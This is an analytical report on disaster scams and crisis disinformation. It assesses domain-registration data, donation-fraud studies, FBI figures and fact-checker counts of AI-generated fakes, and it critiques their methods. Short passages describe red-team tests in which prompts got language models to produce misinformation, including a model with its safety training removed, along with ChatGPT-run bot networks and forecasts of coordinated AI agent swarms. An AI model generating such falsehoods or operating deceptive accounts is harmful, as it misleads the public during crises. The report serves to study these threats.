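Many scams need a website, and registering a new web address creates a record even if no victim reports the scam. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, used these records to look for scams during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Registrations Related to COVID-19* (Lloyd, 2021) describes how ICANN searched new domain registrations each day for terms such as "covid", "corona" and "pandemic", in several languages. ICANN then checked each matching name against four public services that record malware and phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or bank details. If the evidence was insufficient, it checked the name again every week for four weeks.

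New domain name registrations peaked at 5,543 on 4 April 2020. Monthly registrations fell from 88,537 that April to 23,952 in June and 5,979 by July 2021. Of the 210,939 names registered between May 2020 and August 2021, 12,860, or 6.1 percent, were reported at least once. Only 3,791, or 1.8 percent, had strong evidence or several independent reports against them. The great majority were harmless, empty, or held by people hoping to resell them.

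These percentages leave out most of what this section covers. The project did not look for scams, so it did not check whether a site selling face masks ever sent any. It also covered only addresses with general endings such as .com, not national ones, and the percentages omit April 2020, the busiest month. Some errors make the percentages too high. Over two days in February 2021, someone registered about 220 names that began with "myvaccine" and ended with an American state. An outside service flagged them, but ICANN found only empty pages.

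A later total from ICANN (2022) is close to the looser estimate. Of 438,819 domain names examined since the start of the pandemic, 23,452 (5.3 percent) seemed active and malicious at some point. By then the project also covered the war in Ukraine. Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, extracted 167,000 pandemic-related names from a database of 260 million and concluded that it had become harder to tell legitimate registrations from the rest.

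Published counts of domain names linked to recent disasters come mainly from companies that sell protection against scam sites. BforeAI's *Malicious Domain Activity During the Los Angeles Wildfires* (2025) analyses 119 names registered between 8 and 13 January 2025. *Texas Flood Scams Expose Disaster Relief Vulnerabilities* (Apostol, 2025) reports more than 70 suspicious names within ten days of the start of the 2025 floods. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, DomainTools listed over 1,000 new names and found that most hurricane-related names concerned legal services, insurance, cleanup or charity, which honest businesses offer too.

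A suspicious domain name is not necessarily being used for fraud. After Hurricane Helene, BforeAI told The Record that it had found names aimed at people making claims. They looked like preparation for later misuse, but the company had found no active malicious use. If ICANN's percentages held for Los Angeles, between two and seven of the 119 names would have carried phishing or malware. The true number could be higher, because the company may have discarded harmless names before it counted.

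Fake donation sites may have become less common. Ullrich writes that they first appeared in large numbers after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and have since declined somewhat, partly because of police attention. This is an experienced observer's impression, and scammers may have moved to social media instead.

### Donation fraud on social media

*Pirates of Charity* (Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of fake appeals on social media, searched for appeals across many causes rather than starting from a crisis. It searched X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Telegram three times between March and May 2024, using 78 phrases that paired words such as "donate" with causes such as earthquakes, cancer or Ukraine. The searches returned 151,966 accounts and about 3 million posts.

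The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o, to remove accounts that had nothing to do with donations, which left 37,347. Of these, they kept only accounts whose web links, email addresses or phone numbers security services had flagged as high-risk. A link counted only if at least two services flagged it, because a manual check showed that single flags were often mistaken. That left 832 accounts, which they treated as scammers. PayPal confirmed that accounts the team had shared with it were involved in various kinds of wrongdoing.

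Disaster relief was the third most common theme, used by 87 scammers (about a tenth of the total) in 426 posts, behind general pleas for urgent support (185 scammers) and animal rescue (125). The team collected its data at set times and did not track any particular event, so the figures cannot show whether fake appeals surge after a disaster. They do suggest that scammers post fake appeals all year and use new disasters as material.

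Many scam accounts looked established. The median account was created in 2018, or in 2011 on X, and the researchers suspect that scammers had taken over or bought old accounts. About 29 percent of the accounts used an organisation's logo as their profile picture. On Instagram, 79 percent of the scam posts were duplicates.

The count of 832 is probably far too low. The method is best at catching people who reuse their contact details, so someone who opened a new PayPal account and email address the day after an earthquake would have no flags against them and would pass the filter. The researchers acknowledge that they preferred missing scammers to accusing honest fundraisers.

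### What AI has added

The best documented case of AI in a disaster scam comes from a state attorney general's office, which told GAO that it had investigated websites copying the state's emergency page. Some of the sites showed an AI-generated image of the US Vice President and a link for donations. The scam originated overseas. The office had the sites taken down and knew of no one who had given money.

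Ullrich describes a less direct use of the disaster after Helene, in which accounts posted dramatic pictures they had made with AI or copied from others. He believes most wanted followers, perhaps to scam them later, and some wanted the money platforms pay for views.

Official warnings claim more about AI than the cases show. The FBI's notice says that AI "may be used" to make a fraud look more legitimate but gives no example or count. GAO's blog post says that AI, text messages and social media have made scams more frequent and harder to detect, but the report it introduces has no figures on how often scammers use AI.

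The best numbers come from the FBI's 2025 data, which includes a separate AI section for the first time. About 22,000 of roughly 1 million complaints (2.2 percent) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3 percent). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which have little to do with disasters.

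Impersonation of government officials is the fraud category closest to disaster fraud. According to Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026), complaints rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, and losses rose from about $405 million to $797 million. The article links the increase to AI voice and messaging tools, but only 260 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $7 million, mentioned AI. Even if all 260 were additional complaints, they would account for less than 2 percent of the increase in complaints.

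These counts surely miss some AI use. The FBI told The Register, in a statement quoted by Shadow AI Watch, that it identifies AI cases from what complainants write and the keywords they use. But people fooled by a cloned voice believe they spoke to a human, and victims can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or a program wrote it, so they will mention AI less often as it improves.

The keyword method can also overcount. A victim of a fake "AI trading" investment would mention AI even if the scammer had used none. This may matter most in investment fraud, where the AI losses are concentrated. The 2.2 percent measures how often victims suspect or mention AI, so it isn't an estimate of how often criminals use it.

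Where the evidence is thin, we can consider what scammers could do with AI that was difficult before. The fake crowdfunding pages after the Los Angeles fires used photographs of real victims, which are free to copy. But a victim may recognise the picture, and the FBI advises donors to search for earlier uses of an image. A newly generated face has no earlier uses to find and does not show a real person who could complain.

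AI also makes some older advice less reliable. GAO's list of warning signs for fake charity sites includes poor spelling, poor grammar and basic design. A scammer can fix the spelling and grammar in seconds with any current chatbot. Donors who rely on those signs may now trust a fake site because its English is good.

AI's benefit to scammers is less clear in phone scams. In the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and asks for money. Ullrich attributes the recent improvement in these scams to simpler methods than voice cloning, though cloned voices seem well suited to such calls. Scammers can now often identify people who live in the disaster area, and they frequently send text messages, which require no voice. When phone lines are cut, the family also cannot call the real relative to check.

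### What reduces losses

Prevention matters more than recovery because, according to officials GAO interviewed, getting money back after a scam can be difficult or impossible. Few preventive measures have estimates of how much they save, and the strongest estimates come from settings other than disasters.

Since 2024 the FBI's Operation Level Up has contacted people while they are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), it has warned more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 each. The saving depends on an assumption about what the victims would otherwise have paid. The method suits frauds that take repeated payments over weeks, because there is time for a warning, but a fake disaster appeal usually needs only one payment.

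Bagdoyan cites Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together government, police, industry and consumer groups to share data and disrupt scams. The Australian government credits it with a 13.1 percent fall in reported scam losses from 2022 to 2023. The figure reflects one year's change in losses from all kinds of scams, with no comparison group, so other causes could explain part of the fall.

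Takedowns do remove scam sites. ICANN often found that, by the time it had strong enough evidence to report a pandemic-related address, the company that had registered or hosted it had already acted. ICANN did not measure whether the company acted before anyone lost money. Tools that spot AI-made images could speed up takedowns, but they would not help against a page that uses a real victim's photograph.

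Checks by fundraising sites and payment companies look promising because they happen before the money moves. *Pirates of Charity* found its 832 accounts using only public information and commercial risk scores, and recommends that platforms and payment services block such accounts. A platform could run the same checks on any account that asks for donations. There seems to be no published estimate of how much these checks would save. GAO interviewed one crowdfunding platform for its report but gives no results from the platform's safeguards.

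Officials told GAO that electronic transfers now move too fast to trace. Holding a suspicious payment for a few days would address that problem. A short delay does little harm to donations, because a charity can usually wait. Relief payments are harder, because any delay long enough to expose an impostor also keeps money from a family without a home.

Checking a contractor's licence before paying is cheap and would probably have exposed some of the frauds that ended in court. The Sarasota contractor did not appear in any licensing records. After the 2018 California wildfires, a construction company paid a subcontractor $17,000 before his poor work made it suspicious. It then discovered that the licence number he had given belonged to someone else.

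Most agencies rely on public education, including posters at relief centres, cards that police hand to survivors, and FEMA's rumour page, which states that applying for aid is free. GAO describes these efforts at length but gives no measure of whether they prevent losses.

Hotlines give investigators leads, but many complaints are second-hand or lack names. Prosecutors also often pass over small cases because an investigation may cost more than the victim lost. A dishonest contractor with 38 victims is worth pursuing, but a fake appeal that takes $20 from each of a thousand strangers may not come to any one prosecutor's attention.

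The Department of Justice closed the National Center for Disaster Fraud as a formal entity on 31 March 2026. The support centre at Louisiana State University that ran its hotline still takes complaints for more than ten federal agencies, which also have their own forms. But the National Center's records linked each complaint to a particular disaster, which other federal data seldom do. Unless another agency takes over that task, it will be harder to tell whether scams have risen after the next hurricane.

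## How much false crisis material is made with AI?

Fact-checkers find AI in about a tenth to a third of the false material they examine, depending on the month and who is counting. The share has grown greatly since 2023, but in every count most false material still comes from older methods, such as inventing a story or reusing an old video. These figures are rough because none comes from a random sample of posts about a crisis, and most cover falsehoods on every subject, including elections and football.

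### Fact-checkers' monthly counts

The most useful series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers. Every month it asks its member organisations how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of these concerned material created or altered with AI. The network's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the questionnaire goes to 55 organisations covering Norway and every EU country, and about 35 usually answer.

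| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025) reported a record share of AI-generated disinformation, and EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) reported another record for December. The share rose further to 20 percent in January 2026, was the same in March, and had dropped to about 11 percent by May. After its long rise in 2025, the share now fluctuates.

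Crises explain only some of the changes. In February, AI fakes were often about Ukrainian athletes at the Winter Olympics and celebrities supposedly linked to the Epstein case, according to EDMO (2026). EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in June mostly to a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans, many of them sexualised.

The count covers articles rather than false posts, so a fake video that spreads to ten countries may be counted ten times if ten organisations each write about it. The organisations that respond also change from month to month. For example, the German news agency dpa contributed in March and September but not in June. The share partly reflects what fact-checkers choose to examine.

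For October 2026, IDMO's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026), a monthly report from the network's Italian branch, puts the share of fact-checking articles about AI fakes at 18 percent in the EU and 31.6 percent in Italy (42 of 133 articles). Italians may see more AI fakes than other Europeans, but the Italian figure comes from only three publishers, and their choices about what to check could account for much of the gap.

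These counts probably include almost no AI-written text, because a false sentence looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. For example, a fact-checker who examined the false name that the AI-driven site Channel3Now gave the Southport suspect would ordinarily record only that the name was false. The shares are best read as applying to pictures, video and sound.

A second tally, from the image-checking website ImageWhisperer, is about twice as high. Its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 943 claims that fact-checkers around the world examined in March 2026, and classes 313 of them (33 percent) as involving AI. According to ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, the claims come from 49 organisations through a Google database. The two tallies describe the AI category in nearly the same words, so they probably differ because they cover different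 organisations and classify doubtful cases differently. This twofold gap is a fair indication of how precise any such figure is.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, setting off one of the largest waves of false material that European fact-checkers have recorded. By 4 March, Chopra (2026) was reporting for the news agency AFP that supporters of both sides were posting AI-generated combat scenes and recycled footage. Recycled footage is real video or pictures of another event, or scenes from a video game, presented as the current crisis.

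EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026) counts 665 fact-checks in March about the war, or 39 percent of the month's total. Gaza was the next most common topic, with 85. The AI fakes included an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that AI-generated videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the war.

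EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) suggests that there was so much of this material because platforms pay for shocking content and because military censorship kept independent journalists away from the fighting, which left a shortage of real pictures. The second reason is a particularly severe case of the information gap.

EDMO does not say how many of the 665 fact-checks about the war involved AI, but the share must be below 51 percent. Across all subjects, 338 fact-checks in March involved AI, and some of those were about other things, such as the Hungarian election campaign.

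For a rough estimate, we can assume that the share of fact-checks involving AI stayed at February's 17 percent for all subjects other than the war. There were 1,025 fact-checks on those subjects in March, so about 173 would have involved AI. That leaves 165 involving AI among the 665 fact-checks about the war, or about a quarter. The 17 percent could be too high or too low, but the estimate would have to double to reach the upper limit.

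Fact-checks involving AI rose by 60 percent from February to March, while other fact-checks rose by 30 percent, so the war did increase AI's share. But 310 (71 percent) of the 437 additional fact-checks in March concerned material made without AI. Adjusting for February's three fewer days lowers the 71 percent to about 65 percent.

The worldwide tally shows the same pattern. ImageWhisperer found AI in 278 of 802 claims in February, or 35 percent, then in 33 percent in March and 34 percent in April. Full AI generation was the most common single method in all three months. The most common type of claim was an invented text claim in February and April, and old media in a new context in March. In this tally, the war raised the number of AI fakes but not their share, because other falsehoods increased in about the same proportion.

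By June the war accounted for 18 of the European network's 1,361 fact-checks. False claims about it had presumably become less common, although fact-checkers may also have lost interest.

How large the problem looks also depends on what is counted. The rating organisation NewsGuard had identified 18 false Iranian claims about the war by 6 March (Lahiri, 2026, Euronews). European fact-checkers wrote 665 articles in March, and users of X wrote more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI in the war's first weeks. These figures are compatible, since thousands of posts can repeat one claim, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the war.

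### Notes on X

The 5,000 notes come from the Brookings study, the most direct attempt to measure AI's share on a single platform. X's Community Notes programme lets users write short notes that add context to posts. X shows a note under a post only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful, but it publishes data on all notes, so researchers can also search the ones it never shows.

The study looked for notes containing words related to AI. Such notes made up about 1.5 percent of the total around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8 percent in early 2026. After the Iran war began, their number reached its highest level since generative AI became widely available.

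The number of notes differs from the number of false posts, because several users can write notes on one video and a false post that nobody challenges gets none. One popular AI fake might therefore add more to the count than hundreds of obscure recycled ones. Notes also cover every subject on X, so the 7 to 8 percent is not specific to the war.

The keywords catch some notes that have nothing to do with AI-generated media. The list includes "bot", which users often write when they accuse an account of being automated. It also includes "palm", which can mean a tree as well as a Google language model, and "copilot", which can mean a person who flies a plane as well as a Microsoft product. In a war with many air strikes, some notes may well have been about aircraft copilots.

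The search can miss notes as well. The published list of search terms is in English and contains none of the usual French or Spanish terms for AI. It also leaves out the video generators Sora and Veo, although a note that names one of them will usually contain "AI" too.

Even a correct match shows only that the note's writer mentioned AI. The writer may be mistaken, or may be defending real footage that someone has called fake. Brookings acknowledges this and adds that some users probably dismiss true material as AI-generated because it is inconvenient.

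Stray matches at a constant rate would make the growth look smaller than it was. If matches such as "palm" made up one percentage point of all notes in both periods, the real share would have risen from about 0.5 percent to between 6 and 7 percent, which is steeper than the published rise. Growing suspicion is a more serious problem. If users in 2026 were quicker to suspect AI than users in 2024, the share would rise even if the number of fakes stayed the same, and a keyword search can't distinguish more suspicion from more fakes. Someone could test this by drawing a few hundred notes at random from each period and checking the posts they refer to.

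The growth is probably at least partly real, because fact-checkers' counts, which do not depend on the suspicions of ordinary users, also rose over the same period. Brookings describes a steady rise in the months before the war, with surges after the Bondi Beach attack and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

### How often fact-checkers are certain

Professionals often cannot tell for certain whether AI made something. The best evidence of this comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 articles that the charity published between January 2025 and March 2026 and that at least raised the possibility that AI had played a part. They found most by searching the charity's website for "AI", "artificial" and similar words, added some that the charity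 had logged internally as possibly related to AI, and removed irrelevant results by hand.

The researchers then read how firmly each article had put its verdict.

| Verdict on AI's role | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unequivocal | 33 | 29% |
| "Almost certainly", or similar | 13 | 12% |
| Weaker, or no assessment | 66 | 59% |

The 66 weaker articles described AI use as anything from "very likely" to "possible", or did not address the question. Many of them surely concerned AI fakes. The finding reflects what fact-checkers could establish, and it does not mean that 59 percent of the suspected fakes were not made with AI.

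This does affect the monthly counts. The European organisations may apply a stricter test than this study used to include articles, since they report material as created or altered with AI. But if their confidence were distributed like Full Fact's, only about 8 percent of March's fact-checks would have certainly or almost certainly involved AI, compared with the published 20 percent. A range of 8 to 20 percent is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty.

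*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cannot be used to estimate what share of falsehoods are made with AI, because the researchers selected articles that mentioned AI and so had no ordinary falsehoods for comparison. The paper opens with the claim that more people in the UK see more AI-made falsehoods than ever before. This is very plausible, but the 112 articles are not evidence for it, and a rise in the number of articles could also come from fact-checkers paying more attention to AI.

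The study is also not mainly about crises. Politics appears in 71 of the 112 articles, most often as fake videos of politicians announcing policies that do not exist. The wars in the Middle East are one of several smaller themes. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged the material only narrowly inaccurate in 18 cases, so material can involve AI without misleading anyone about anything important.

### Fifteen crises

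The Alan Turing Institute counted crises, not posts. Its February 2026 report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, found that AI-related information threats played a significant role in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. That is nearly one a month. Stockwell's count includes the Southport attack and 14 later crises.

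The institute collected only cases where AI had turned up, so its count doesn't show what share of major crises involved AI. That share would be three quarters if 20 major crises happened in those 18 months, but one in twenty if 300 did.

An earlier study from the same institute found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023, or 17 percent, TechInformed reports. It could give a percentage because it also counted the elections where it found no such signs. Elections are easier to count than crises because they have official dates and published lists. Nobody publishes an equivalent list of crises, so researchers would have to decide in advance what qualifies, for example every attack with more than a certain number of deaths, and then look equally hard for AI in each one, including those that received little coverage in English.

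Even a complete list of crises involving AI would not show how much of the false material AI produced, because a crisis with one AI picture counts the same as a crisis with ten thousand. The 15 crises also include uses of AI beyond fake pictures, such as networks of automated accounts and attempts to corrupt the data that developers use to train models. Stockwell writes that after the Southport attack, people circulated AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. A count of false claims might reasonably leave these songs out because they were incitement.

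AI turned up in at least 15 crises in a year and a half, across terrorist attacks, riots and wars, so its use after such events is no longer unusual.

### From recycled footage to AI fakes

In the early days of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023, AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled pictures, according to Brookings. Few people then had access to convincing video generators, while old footage of air strikes in Gaza and elsewhere was plentiful.

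AI's share of the false material had visibly grown by the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when AI fakes circulated widely. In the larger war of 2026, about a quarter of the European fact-checks probably dealt with AI-generated material, if the estimate above is right. There is no matching calculation for 2023, so the size of the increase is unknown, but the notes on X and the fact-checkers' counts clearly show that the share grew.

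Recycled footage still circulates. In March 2026 fact-checkers found old, unrelated photographs presented as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh, and a misleading video that supposedly showed a strike on the Israeli prime minister's house. Old footage is free and looks real because it is real. Burning buildings also look much the same from one city to another, so there is little reason to generate one with AI.

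AI has an advantage over recycled footage when no suitable footage exists. For example, there was no old video of an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah to reuse. This may be why AI fakes in the Iran war often showed victories and humiliations, while recycled footage tended to show explosions, though people also generated plenty of explosions with AI.

People now make AI fakes of natural disasters too. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026. False videos of an eruption of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau spread in the same month, and EDMO thinks money was the likely motive for both. There is plenty of old footage of floods and eruptions, so scarcity can't be the reason. Generating flood footage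 may now be as easy as finding it.

IDMO describes AI images from October that showed Paris in flames, looted shops and elderly people being robbed during the French protests. The protests were real, but the images exaggerated their violence. A count that classifies each item as either true or false will record such images as AI fakes but omit their connection to a real event. Recycled footage is also usually attached to a real event.

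## Does AI make crisis deception faster, larger or more convincing?

AI has made false crisis material cheaper to produce. There is much less evidence that it also makes deception faster, helps it reach more people or makes it more believable. These claims need separate tests, because a fake that appears within an hour may not spread, and even one that reaches millions may convince few of them.

### How soon the fakes appear

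Two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney on the evening of 14 December 2025 and killed 15 people. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, a human rights lawyer, who photographed his own bloodied face. The photograph was on X two hours after he was shot (McGuirk, 2026, *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'*). A fake showed him laughing while a make-up artist applied the blood.

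Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, found the fake in an X post dated 15 December. According to the posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, the post from which Thompson took the real photograph went up at 9.47 pm Sydney time and the fake at 5.31 pm the next day, a little under 20 hours later. Someone may have posted the fake earlier, so the true delay could be shorter.

The pro-Kremlin site Pravda published the image late that night, according to *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack* (Taouk, Workman and Hair, 2025). The fake was apparently already on X, so Pravda was probably not the first to post it.

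Another Bondi falsehood did not depend on a picture. An article on The Daily, a website created on the day of the attack, credited an invented IT professional named Edward Crabtree with disarming one of the gunmen. The man who actually did so was Ahmed Al Ahmed, the son of Syrian parents. Taouk and colleagues do not say whether AI wrote the article, and a person could have written it in a few minutes.

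The French case also began without AI. Protests over the cost of living turned violent in Paris on 17 October 2026. That evening Dominique Rizet, a commentator on police matters, told viewers of the news channel BFMTV that he had just read a police message about a couple aged 80. He said attackers had robbed them and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) notes that Rizet did not claim to have seen the attack and that the broadcast did not show the couple.

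| Paris time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October, evening | BFMTV airs the unconfirmed story |
| 18 October, 14:11 | A Turkish news site reports it as fact and mentions images of the couple |
| 18 October, 14:29 | An X account posts a "widely circulating" photo of the couple |
| 18 October, 19:24 | The website of Russian state television reports the story as fact |
| 19 October, 09:00 | A French news site doubts the story and points to AI-generated images |
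| 19 October | The Paris prosecutor's office says it has no information supporting the claim |

The Turkish report is *Fransa'da sınır tanımayan yağma! 80 yaşındaki çift bile hedef oldu* (2026). The Russian one, Ананьева's *Пожилую пару ограбили в Париже и оставили в белье посреди улицы* (2026), cites the French magazine Entrevue. Leduc raised the early doubts in *Rumeur ou drame avéré* (2026). Lead Stories found that the picture on X carried SynthID, a watermark that some AI generators hide in their output, and an OpenAI checking tool confirmed that the company's software had made it. The picture is therefore fake, but nobody has shown that the attack did not happen.

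If BFMTV aired the story between 6 pm and midnight, the X post followed 14 to 20 hours later. That is close to the delay at Bondi, but two cases are too few to establish a typical figure.

People who make fakes have more warning before a hurricane. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the Associated Press reported that AI-generated videos were drawing millions of views while the storm was still crossing the Caribbean. One showed four sharks in a hotel pool, an updated version of the fake shark that circulated after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Forecasters had tracked Melissa for days, so anyone could have prepared such a video before landfall.

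The shortest documented delay was less than three hours, after the Southport stabbings in July 2024, when an X account shared an AI image of bearded men in Muslim dress, one waving a knife, behind a crying child. The image was not presented as a photograph of the event. *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence* (Quinn and Milmo, 2024) reports that it had 900,000 views by 2 August. Propaganda like this can appear sooner because it needs only a theme, whereas the Bondi fake depended on Ostrovsky's real photograph and the French one on Rizet's story.

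None of these delays is shorter than those of older methods. After the Boston bombing in 2013, a user took only minutes to attach a photograph of an unrelated girl to the rumour about a dead child. Broderick McDonald, who co-wrote the Alan Turing Institute's report on AI in crises, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* that AI-generated misinformation often shapes narratives "almost immediately" while journalists need hours or days. He is right about journalists, but people who reuse old pictures have had the same head start for years. AI has mainly shortened the time needed to make a picture that fits a particular story, which used to take some skill with editing software.

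### How much one producer can make

In October 2026 the Australian news agency AAP examined Aussie News Today, a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that posed as an Australian news site. Summers, in *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*, reports that the page posted several times a day about real events, using invented pictures. On 3 October a car hit a crowd of rugby league fans in Newcastle, and the page posted a made-up picture of the scene that day. Two days later a woman allegedly stabbed a man in the hand at a Sydney cinema, and the page showed a man being loaded into an ambulance outside a building that looks nothing like the cinema. It also posted an invented scene of a military accident that had killed a soldier, and a video of a burning theatre far grander than the derelict one that had caught fire.

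One person with a folder of old photographs could publish several posts a day without AI. But AI has changed which events are profitable to post about. Suppose a page earns $1 for every thousand views. If a picture costs $5 in labour, the post needs 5,000 views to break even, and if the picture costs five cents, it needs 50. At the lower cost, the page can profit from illustrating a hand wound in a Sydney suburb for an audience on another continent.

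Pages run from Vietnam have done the same with people injured in attacks. Helen Haines, an Australian member of parliament, lost both legs after a vehicle struck her outside her office in October 2026. On 16 November she said in a statement that she was recovering. The next day a page called AUS Daily News posted an AI image of her addressing the press from a wheelchair, with an invented quotation. Driver reports in *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages* that the posts led readers to a website full of advertisements.

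After the Bondi attack, several Vietnam-run pages shared an AI-generated picture of a wounded police officer in hospital. AAP FactCheck's *Fake news pages share AI image of wounded Bondi cop* found only one genuine picture of him in hospital, on a fundraising page, with his face blurred. An AI generator could show readers the face they wanted to see, which his family or colleagues had kept private.

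These cases show what a small operation can do, but none includes a count from before the producer adopted AI. The best before-and-after evidence concerns a state-backed campaign that Wack and colleagues studied in 2025. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings that the campaign published more articles after it adopted AI and that a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The timing is consistent with AI raising output, but the campaign could also have gained money or staff in the same period.

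People in the AI industry describe much larger gains. Kurt Muehmel of the AI company Dataiku says in the MIT Sloan article that one operator can set up dozens of sites and generate hundreds of articles in minutes. This is technically easy, but the number of articles someone can produce is a poor measure of deception, because articles deceive people only if they are read.

### Automated accounts and coordinated agents

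Networks of social media accounts already use AI to write posts. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to write their posts with ChatGPT. They found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's refusals, such as statements that an AI language model could not comply. This method catches careless operators, so the networks researchers know about are probably the worst-run.

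Evidence from crises is weaker. Stockwell does not report whether AI wrote the inauthentic accounts' posts about the Liverpool suspect. Simple scripts have run automated accounts for well over a decade, so a network of such accounts does not show that a language model was involved.

The forecast that worries researchers most concerns AI swarms, which Schroeder and colleagues define as groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the reactions they get. A swarm could imitate a community of people who argue and gradually agree, rather than repeating a slogan from many accounts as an ordinary botnet does. They report that there is currently "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Small models on ordinary computers can already cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of a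 chosen character, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory.

Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement and AI supplies volume and translation. This seems the better forecast for crises too. An account that joins a neighbourhood group an hour after an earthquake has no history there, so a swarm would need identities its operators had spent months building. Operators would probably redirect existing networks to a crisis.

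NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence takes a stronger position. Its *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) argues that people can already build largely autonomous disinformation systems with commercial tools. In tests of eight language models, the success rate of prompts designed to elicit misinformation ranged from 5.75 percent for one of Anthropic's Claude models to 80 percent for an open model with its safety training removed. The tests are good evidence that safety training does not stop a determined operator, but they cannot establish that the falsehoods would find readers.

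### How far the fakes travel

The most quoted audience figure for a crisis fake is Stockwell's 10 million views for the Bondi image, but Stockwell gives no source for it. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* records more than 41,000 likes on X. At 10 million views, that would be about one like per 240 views, which is a believable rate, so the figure is plausible but unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reports that one post of the French picture had passed 3 million views by 19 October.

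Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, including repeat views and views of posts that shared the picture to debunk it. These cases also became known because they spread widely, so they are weak evidence about the typical fake. A second manipulated picture of Ostrovsky, which showed him in hospital without a wound, drew nearly a million views, according to AAP FactCheck's *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images*. If the figure for the first picture is right, the second drew less than a tenth as many views, despite having the same subject and using similar technology.

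One statistic that seems to measure AI's effect on reach directly comes from a study of a single X account. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites the study when it states that violent and xenophobic AI material was three times as likely to be seen as other content during the riots after the Southport attack.

*The Weaponisation of AI* (Buarque, 2025) covers all 388 posts that the account made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. It identifies 39 AI-generated images illustrating the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that migrants are deliberately replacing white Europeans, or two related theories. The posts with these images averaged 1.14 million views. *The X factor* (Buarque, 2026) adds that this was nearly three times the average for other content, and that one of the posts had 11 million views.

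The submission changes this finding in several ways. An average of three times as many views per post does not make a given person three times as likely to see one. The comparison was with the account's other posts, not with ordinary content on X. The stabbings happened on 29 July, so 25 of the study's 32 days came before the attack, which the submission misdates to September. The researchers collected the view counts in October, after posts had been gathering views for more than two months.

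A few large posts can also dominate an average. The 39 posts averaged 1.14 million views, or about 44.5 million in total, and the biggest post supplied a quarter of that. The other 38 averaged about 880,000. If other content averaged 380,000, as a ratio of three implies, excluding the biggest post lowers the ratio to about 2.3. That would still be a large difference, but it depends heavily on a handful of posts, so a median would be more informative.

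A harder problem is that the AI images may not have caused the difference. The account's owner chose which messages to illustrate with AI and may have saved it for the most inflammatory ones. Posts with pictures may also attract more attention than posts without them, however the pictures were made. A fairer test would compare the 39 AI images with the other 113 or so posts in which the same account illustrated the same conspiracy theories without AI. Neither article includes that comparison. Buarque writes that the finding "proves" that AI visuals can significantly increase virality, but it shows only that this account's AI posts did well.

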